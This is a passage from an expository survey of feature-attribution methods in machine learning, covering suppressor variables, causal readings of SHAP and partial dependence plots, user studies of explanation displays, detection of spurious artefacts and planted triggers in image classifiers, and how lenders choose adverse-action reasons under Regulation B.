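Haufe and colleagues argue that a method misleads its users if it credits X₂. They propose a criterion called the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature with a nonzero attribution is, by itself, statistically associated with the label.

Their main example is a more general version of the two sensors. The label Z is again +1 or −1, and the features are X₁ = Z + H₁ and X₂ = H₂. The two noises follow normal distributions with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and have a correlation of c. The best linear classifier uses a multiple of

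X₁ − (c × s₁/s₂) × X₂

so it ignores X₂ only if the noises are uncorrelated. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the weight of X₂ is 2.4 times as large as that of X₁. Keeping only the features with the largest weights would therefore not remove the suppressor.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what many methods give X₂ in this example. Drawing on this and earlier work, Haufe and colleagues list the methods that can credit a suppressor:

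- gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP and a relative of LRP
- LIME and counterfactual explanations
- Shapley values (depending on the value function) and both versions of SHAP
- permutation importance and partial dependence plots
- pixel flipping, a faithfulness test that removes features and measures the damage.

Such tests can't expose the problem. Removing X₂ makes the predictions worse, so a method that credits X₂ passes.

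Wilming and colleagues also found methods that assign X₂ zero attribution. One of them, Pattern, computes the covariance between each feature and the model's score. In the sensor example, the score equals z, which is independent of X₂, so its covariance with X₂ is zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends this idea to local explanations of nonlinear models.

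Haufe and colleagues argue that the harm comes from what people do with the attributions. They imagine a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might see a large attribution for age and reject the model. A researcher who doesn't know this might report age as a new risk factor.

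They make a similar point about audits of hiring models. Suppose a test gives one group of applicants five extra points for the same ability, and a model subtracts those points. The applicant's group gets a nonzero attribution, which looks like discrimination. But if an auditor made the company remove group as a feature, the five-point advantage would return.

### The reply

A natural reply is that the attribution for X₂ is correct, because the classifier does subtract X₂, and that a reader who infers that X₂ is related to the label is mistaken. This reply fits Janzing and colleagues' argument for marginal removal, which concerned only causes inside the computer. They noted that outside the computer, the label may even cause the features.

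Haufe and colleagues agree that most methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they question what "use" means. If the noise in the sensor example rises by 1, both sensors rise by 1 and the score stays the same, so in that sense the classifier does not use the noise. If we change only the number the program receives for X₂, the score falls by 1. Janzing and colleagues define a feature's influence by the second kind of change, which is the clearer definition for studying the program itself.

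The two sides mostly have different users in mind. A zero for X₂ would mislead a developer who wants to know which sensors the classifier needs, since accuracy would drop from 100% to 69% without that sensor. A rejected applicant who wants a different output also needs to know how the program uses its inputs. Haufe and colleagues are thinking of doctors who check a model against medical knowledge, scientists looking for new associations, and people looking for something to change in the world. *Null importance* (2026) similarly distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant feature" and sorts methods by the meaning each one targets. It offers the result as a guide to matching methods with questions, not as a ranking.

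The reply is right about what the numbers mean, but readers don't deserve all the blame. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they suggested that a doctor could decide whether to trust a flu prediction from the highlighted symptoms. That works only if highlighted features are normally related to flu.

It is unclear how often suppressors cause trouble in practice. Haufe and colleagues say they occur widely in real data, while *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says their effect on explanations is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between fields. Images may pose a simpler problem. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that attributions mostly followed how visually striking a feature was, whether it was informative, a distraction, or absent from the training data.

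### Is association the right test?

The association criterion also fails when features matter only in combination. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent coin tosses, each +1 or −1, and the label is their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. A method that meets the criterion could not credit either one.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use an example of this kind to show that examining features one at a time is not enough. Burk and colleagues distinguish the association a feature has with the label on its own from the association it has once we know other features. X₂ has only the second kind in both the coin and sensor examples. The examples differ causally, because the second coin helps determine the label, whereas the noise only contaminates a measurement of it.

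Martin and Haufe illustrate the difference with a blood test for diabetes before which the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose reading is

85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if the patient has diabetes) + noise

where the carbohydrates are in grams and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no effect on who has it. For a reading of 120, the formula gives these probabilities:

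| Carbohydrates at breakfast | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| 20 g | 74% |
| 40 g | 11% |
| 60 g | 0.5% |

A large breakfast explains the high blood sugar reading, so diabetes becomes less likely. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative value, and a careless reader might conclude that it protects against diabetes. This is collider bias, which can appear whenever we hold fixed a variable that two others affect, as breakfast and diabetes both affect the reading.

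Their remedy, cc-Shapley, treats the other features as set by intervention instead of observed. Ordinary Shapley values measure how learning about breakfast changes the expected label when we have observed a glucose reading of 120. In cc-Shapley, we imagine that somebody has set the reading to 120 by hand. Such a reading contains no information about diabetes, so learning about breakfast doesn't change the expected label, and breakfast gets zero credit. The glucose reading still gets credit, and the method still uses breakfast to interpret it. In the coin example, both coins get credit.

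Another test of the method used measurements of eight proteins, with the level of one, PKA, as the label. High levels of another protein, PKC, went with slightly more PKA when the other proteins were ignored. The ordinary Shapley values for PKC were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This fits the theory behind the method but doesn't prove that the cc-Shapley values are right, because the calculation assumes that a published diagram of the proteins' causal relations is correct.

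The method's main limitation is that it needs such a diagram, which Martin and Haufe say often takes expert knowledge to obtain. *Causal SHAP* (2025) infers the diagram from the data instead, so its attributions depend on whether the inferred diagram is correct. The cc-Shapley values also describe the label rather than a particular classifier's score, so they could help a scientist studying diabetes but not an auditor who wants to know what a hospital's existing model does.

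### When a causal reading is justified

Cheng and colleagues prove when a model can reveal the direct causes of an outcome. They switch a yes/no feature from 0 to 1 in the model, leave the other features alone, and average the change in the score over the dataset. The average is nonzero for the direct causes, and only for them, if four conditions hold:

- The data include all the relevant variables.
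- None of the features is an effect of the outcome.
- The model's probabilities are exactly right.
- No causal influences happen to cancel out in the data.

The ice-cream model fails the first condition if it has no weather data. The two sensors fail the second condition because z causes X₁. Adjusting either sensor would change the score but not z.

The second condition is often easy to check, since people usually know which measurements come after the outcome, but the first is much harder. If an important cause is missing and none of the features is a cause or an effect of it, Cheng and colleagues advise against any causal reading. If some feature can stand in for the missing cause, the method can still find direct causes, but it may also pick out features that aren't causes.

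Partial dependence plots can in principle also show the size of an effect. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that the plot uses the same formula that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from observational data. The plot's height at an income of 50,000 equals the average outcome we would get by giving everyone that income, provided that the model predicts well, the other features account for every common cause of income and the outcome, and none of those features is an effect of income.

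The last requirement matters because an effect can pass through another feature. Suppose exercise lowers the risk of a heart attack by 3 points, 2 of them by lowering blood pressure. If the model also includes blood pressure, the partial dependence plot for exercise shows a fall of only 1 point. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show this kind of direct effect, and proposes other plots for the total effect. In an additive model, SHAP values come from the same curves, so interpreting them causally requires the same conditions.

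Zhao and Hastie tried to interpret models causally, using data on house prices and air pollution in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that pollution did not affect the other features, such as crime and distance to the centre, and that these features covered all the common causes of pollution and prices. They trained three kinds of model, and in the plots pollution seemed to hardly affect prices until it reached about 0.67, where prices dropped. They said further work was needed to tell whether the drop was causal or due to a common cause they had missed.

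A causal claim about the model's output needs far fewer assumptions than one about the world. In a 2024 talk, *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, Zhao separated explaining a machine from explaining the real world. A model's score depends only on its inputs, so an input and the score cannot share a hidden cause that the plot leaves out. A plot that is sound evidence about a bank's model can therefore still be poor evidence about the bank's borrowers.

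### Asthma and pneumonia

Some applied researchers now warn readers against interpreting attributions causally. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, says that a high SHAP importance for embryo quality is not evidence that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a live birth. Sarpong and Commey say that researchers rarely state the assumptions a causal interpretation needs, and that those assumptions hold even more rarely.

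Zhao and Hastie describe a case where such a reading could have led to deaths. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues reported on several models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. One of them learned simple rules, including one that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, but only because the hospital's policy was to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment.

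An accurate attribution for such a model would show asthma lowering the predicted risk. This would correctly describe the model, and it would match the lower death rate among patients with asthma treated under the existing policy. But if the hospital used the model to decide who could safely go home, patients with asthma would lose the care that had kept their death rate low. The doctors would need to know how dangerous pneumonia is for these patients without intensive care, and the data contained few or no patients with asthma who had gone without it.

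## Do attributions help people judge a classifier?

Even an accurate attribution is useful only if people read it correctly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this for the most common display of text attributions, in which words with larger numbers are coloured more strongly. They showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that judged the sentiment. The colours were random, so any effect of a word's other properties on its rating had to come from the reader.

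Colour strength had by far the largest influence on ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word fills a larger coloured box. Emotional words tended to be rated higher than neutral ones of the same colour, which suggests that people confused a word's importance in the model's decision with the importance they would have given it themselves. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they could not see why it would be important.

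Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, and again with 60 people who saw real attributions from Integrated Gradients. Word length was the only irrelevant property that affected the ratings in all three studies. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length. The studies collected ratings, not decisions, so they don't show how often such misreadings would lead anyone to a wrong conclusion about a model.

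### Predicting the classifier's output

A harder test of understanding is to ask people to predict the classifier's output. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) did this with 335 online participants and three datasets, on wine quality, forest type and personal income. Each case had five features. One group saw only the features' values. A second also saw bars for the features that supported the prediction, and a third saw signed bars for and against it. In each of two sessions, people practised on ten cases and then predicted the output with and without the bars.

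People who saw signed bars did best, slightly ahead of those who saw unsigned bars and clearly ahead of those who saw none, although the statistical significance varied between datasets. The researchers fitted models of several strategies to people's answers to find out how they had reasoned, and found that those who saw signed bars added them up.

Adding up the bars works well, but it doesn't require understanding the classifier. If the attribution satisfies completeness, the total is nearly enough to determine the answer. The cases without bars are better evidence of learning, and in those cases people who had practised with either kind of bar still did better than those who had never seen any.

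Unsigned bars led to more confusion. In 22% to 35% of the sessions, depending on the dataset, people's answers best fitted a strategy that ignored the bars. In another 3% to 7%, people seemed to look for patterns in the bars without considering the features' values. Ordinary users may do worse, because the researchers had excluded 165 people who failed questions about how to read the display.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more accurate attributions improve people's understanding. The researchers showed 200 people wavy curves with a heat map on top. A simulated classifier put a curve in class A if it contained a certain added peak and in class B if it contained an added valley. The curves had many other peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heat map to find the right one. They shifted the heat map sideways by different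 amounts, so that it covered all or only part of the correct region.

After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more, where guessing would get half of them right. They then described the rule they thought the classifier used.

| Heat map's overlap with the correct region | Average share of correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
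| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The first average, for perfect heat maps, combines people who predicted very well with others who stayed close to chance. With an overlap of 70% or less, nobody got more than 75% right. The difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, and the study ruled out a drop of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%. A new method that raised the overlap from 55% to 70% would look like progress on a benchmark but might make no practical difference to its users.

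People's ratings of the explanations correlated with how well those people predicted only when the heat maps were fully correct, so asking users whether an explanation helped them is a poor way to find out whether it misled them.

The study used no real classifier or attribution method, and real methods make errors other than shifting the whole map sideways. The participants also knew nothing about the curves beforehand. A cardiologist reading a heat map over a heartbeat would have prior knowledge to draw on, though such knowledge can also lead people to see what they expect, as it did with the coloured words.

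### Confidence and preference

People often use a classifier's output to make decisions, so attributions should ideally help them notice when the classifier is wrong. The evidence is mixed. Baer and colleagues cite some experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced excessive reliance. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which explanations could make it harder to spot a model's mistakes.

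*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports an audit of Shapley explanations across 3,735 interactions between people and AI. The explanations could make people reviewing predictions more confident without making their decisions more accurate. This is a risk in a bank or hospital, because a more confident reviewer is less likely to overrule a bad prediction. The usual numerical tests of explanation quality were also poor predictors of how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt.

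Some user studies don't test whether people understand the classifier. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which introduces a method for explaining image classifiers, describes a study with 43 participants and 976 trials. People saw images masked according to an explanation and guessed what the object was. They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. When asked which explanation was best, they chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%, even though they recognised objects slightly more often with Grad-CAM.

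Neither result shows which method describes the classifier better. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. A faithful explanation would show the water and hide the boat, so people would often guess wrong. They would usually guess right if they saw an unfaithful explanation that outlined the boat.

### Looking for faults that nobody suspects

Developers often hope that attributions will reveal faults they didn't think to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artefacts to training images so that they could verify that the resulting models relied on these artefacts. They then tested whether explanations would reveal the problem to someone who didn't know which artefact to look for. They tested feature attributions as well as explanations based on concepts and on influential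 training examples.

None of the three types was effective, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. This makes sense for heat maps, which highlight regions of an image but don't show which features of those regions the classifier used. If the map highlights the background, the cause could be the blur, the colour of the grass or a badly chosen baseline. Someone who doesn't already suspect the blur may not think to test for it.

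Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms, where attributions made a model appear to rely on an artefact when it did not. A developer who trusted the maps could therefore miss a real fault and spend time looking for one that did not exist. A later impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues gives reason to expect both kinds of error from methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures how much information explanations contain about whether a network depends on an artefact. It reports that they often contain a lot, but in a form that people often can't see. Software might therefore detect faults from attributions that look normal to a person. But training it would require examples of networks with and without the fault, which developers don't have for a fault nobody has thought of.

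In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier to respond to 12 secret triggers, such as a small patch that makes it choose a particular wrong class. They then tested 16 attribution methods, which often failed to highlight the triggers even on images that contained them.

In practice, finding a planted trigger would be harder still. An attribution explains the output for a given input, so it can't highlight a trigger that isn't there, and whoever planted the trigger would have no reason to include it in the test data. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested methods that generate images to which the classifier responds strongly, since these work without a photograph that contains the trigger.

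### When attributions have exposed an artefact

Attributions have nevertheless exposed some real faults, mostly ones that were easy to recognise once pointed out. LIME, for example, showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on email headers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier with a similar fault. LRP heat maps showed that it often recognised horses by a line of text in the corner of the photograph naming the source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this text.

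The heat map suggested that the classifier relied on the text in horse pictures, and the researchers confirmed this by editing pictures. When they removed the text from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the text onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such explanations change people's minds. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. There was no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from seeing the same pictures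 twice. The result also may not extend to features that are much harder to notice than snow, such as a slight blur.

Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes a materials science study by Redad Mehdi and colleagues, published in *Communications Materials* in October 2026. They trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal structures in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns. Both networks first trained on ordinary photographs, but one also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers then fine-tuned both on 250 real patterns.

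The two networks were about equally accurate in ordinary tests. Attention maps and robustness tests showed that the network without the simulated patterns relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other used the reflections that physicists use. According to Radar Digital, the evidence came from the maps and tests together, so it is unclear how much the maps would have shown alone. The networks estimated quantities instead of choosing classes, so this case closely resembles a classifier relying on an artefact but is not an exact example.

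A strange heat map may have a sensible explanation. *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that classifies diffraction patterns as one of two nickel compounds. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted regions that looked empty instead of the bright spots. This looks like the fault in the titanium study, but the paper suggests that the absence of one compound's spots can help to identify the other. When the researchers shifted a pattern, the highlighted area moved with it, so the network was at least not relying on a fixed position in the image. The explanation is still a guess, which they could test by adding faint spots to the empty regions and seeing whether the prediction changed.

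### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require US lenders to give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the rejection. Shanklin and colleagues explain that this requirement is meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors in their records.

The official commentary on the rule requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must not leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary doesn't require any particular method for choosing the reasons, but it gives two examples. Both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average, which is taken over applicants who just passed or did slightly better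 in one example and over all applicants in the other.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the rule, stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that statement in 2025, along with much other guidance. A 2026 rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results. According to Shanklin and colleagues, neither change affected the duty to give reasons or the commentary on how to choose them.

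They examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed, and for which the bank later applied for a patent. It has three steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand. Several measures of past borrowing, for example, might become "credit history".
2. Use Baseline Shapley to divide the difference in log-odds between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the factors.
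3. Report the factors with the largest contributions.

The first choice to justify is the reference profile. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns 50,000 and uses 60% of their available credit. Each 10,000 drop in income adds 1 to the log-odds of default, as does each 10-percentage-point rise in credit use. Compared with a barely approved applicant who earns 50,000 and uses 40%, income contributes 0 and credit use contributes 2. Compared with an excellent applicant who earns 80,000 and uses 35%, income contributes 3 and credit use 2.5. The second comparison makes income the main reason for the refusal, even though the refused applicant earns as much as the one who was barely approved.

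Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving them. The commentary's first example supports this, and so does the aim of showing people where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature. The law supports a reference near the threshold but doesn't seem to require it, since the commentary's other example compares the applicant with everyone who applied.

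It is less clear how to treat factors that matter only in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if we correct only this factor |
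|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would lower the predicted risk more. If the log-odds had to fall by 3.5 for approval, correcting credit use alone could reverse the decision, but correcting either listed factor alone could not. If the credit bureau had recorded credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

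Ranking factors by the last column can also fail, as can other methods that change one feature at a time. If the 4-point penalty applied when either credit history or credit use was bad, and both were bad, improving only one would not remove the penalty. Each factor would therefore score zero, and the notice would leave out the largest penalty in the application. The Shapley contribution of each factor would still be 2 points.

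Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law leaves this choice open. Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide responsibility for a score, but the rule doesn't define a "principal reason" as one with the largest share of responsibility. A bank that uses them would have to explain why it should choose the reasons it gives applicants by that definition, especially when a different list would better help them correct an error or get approved next time.
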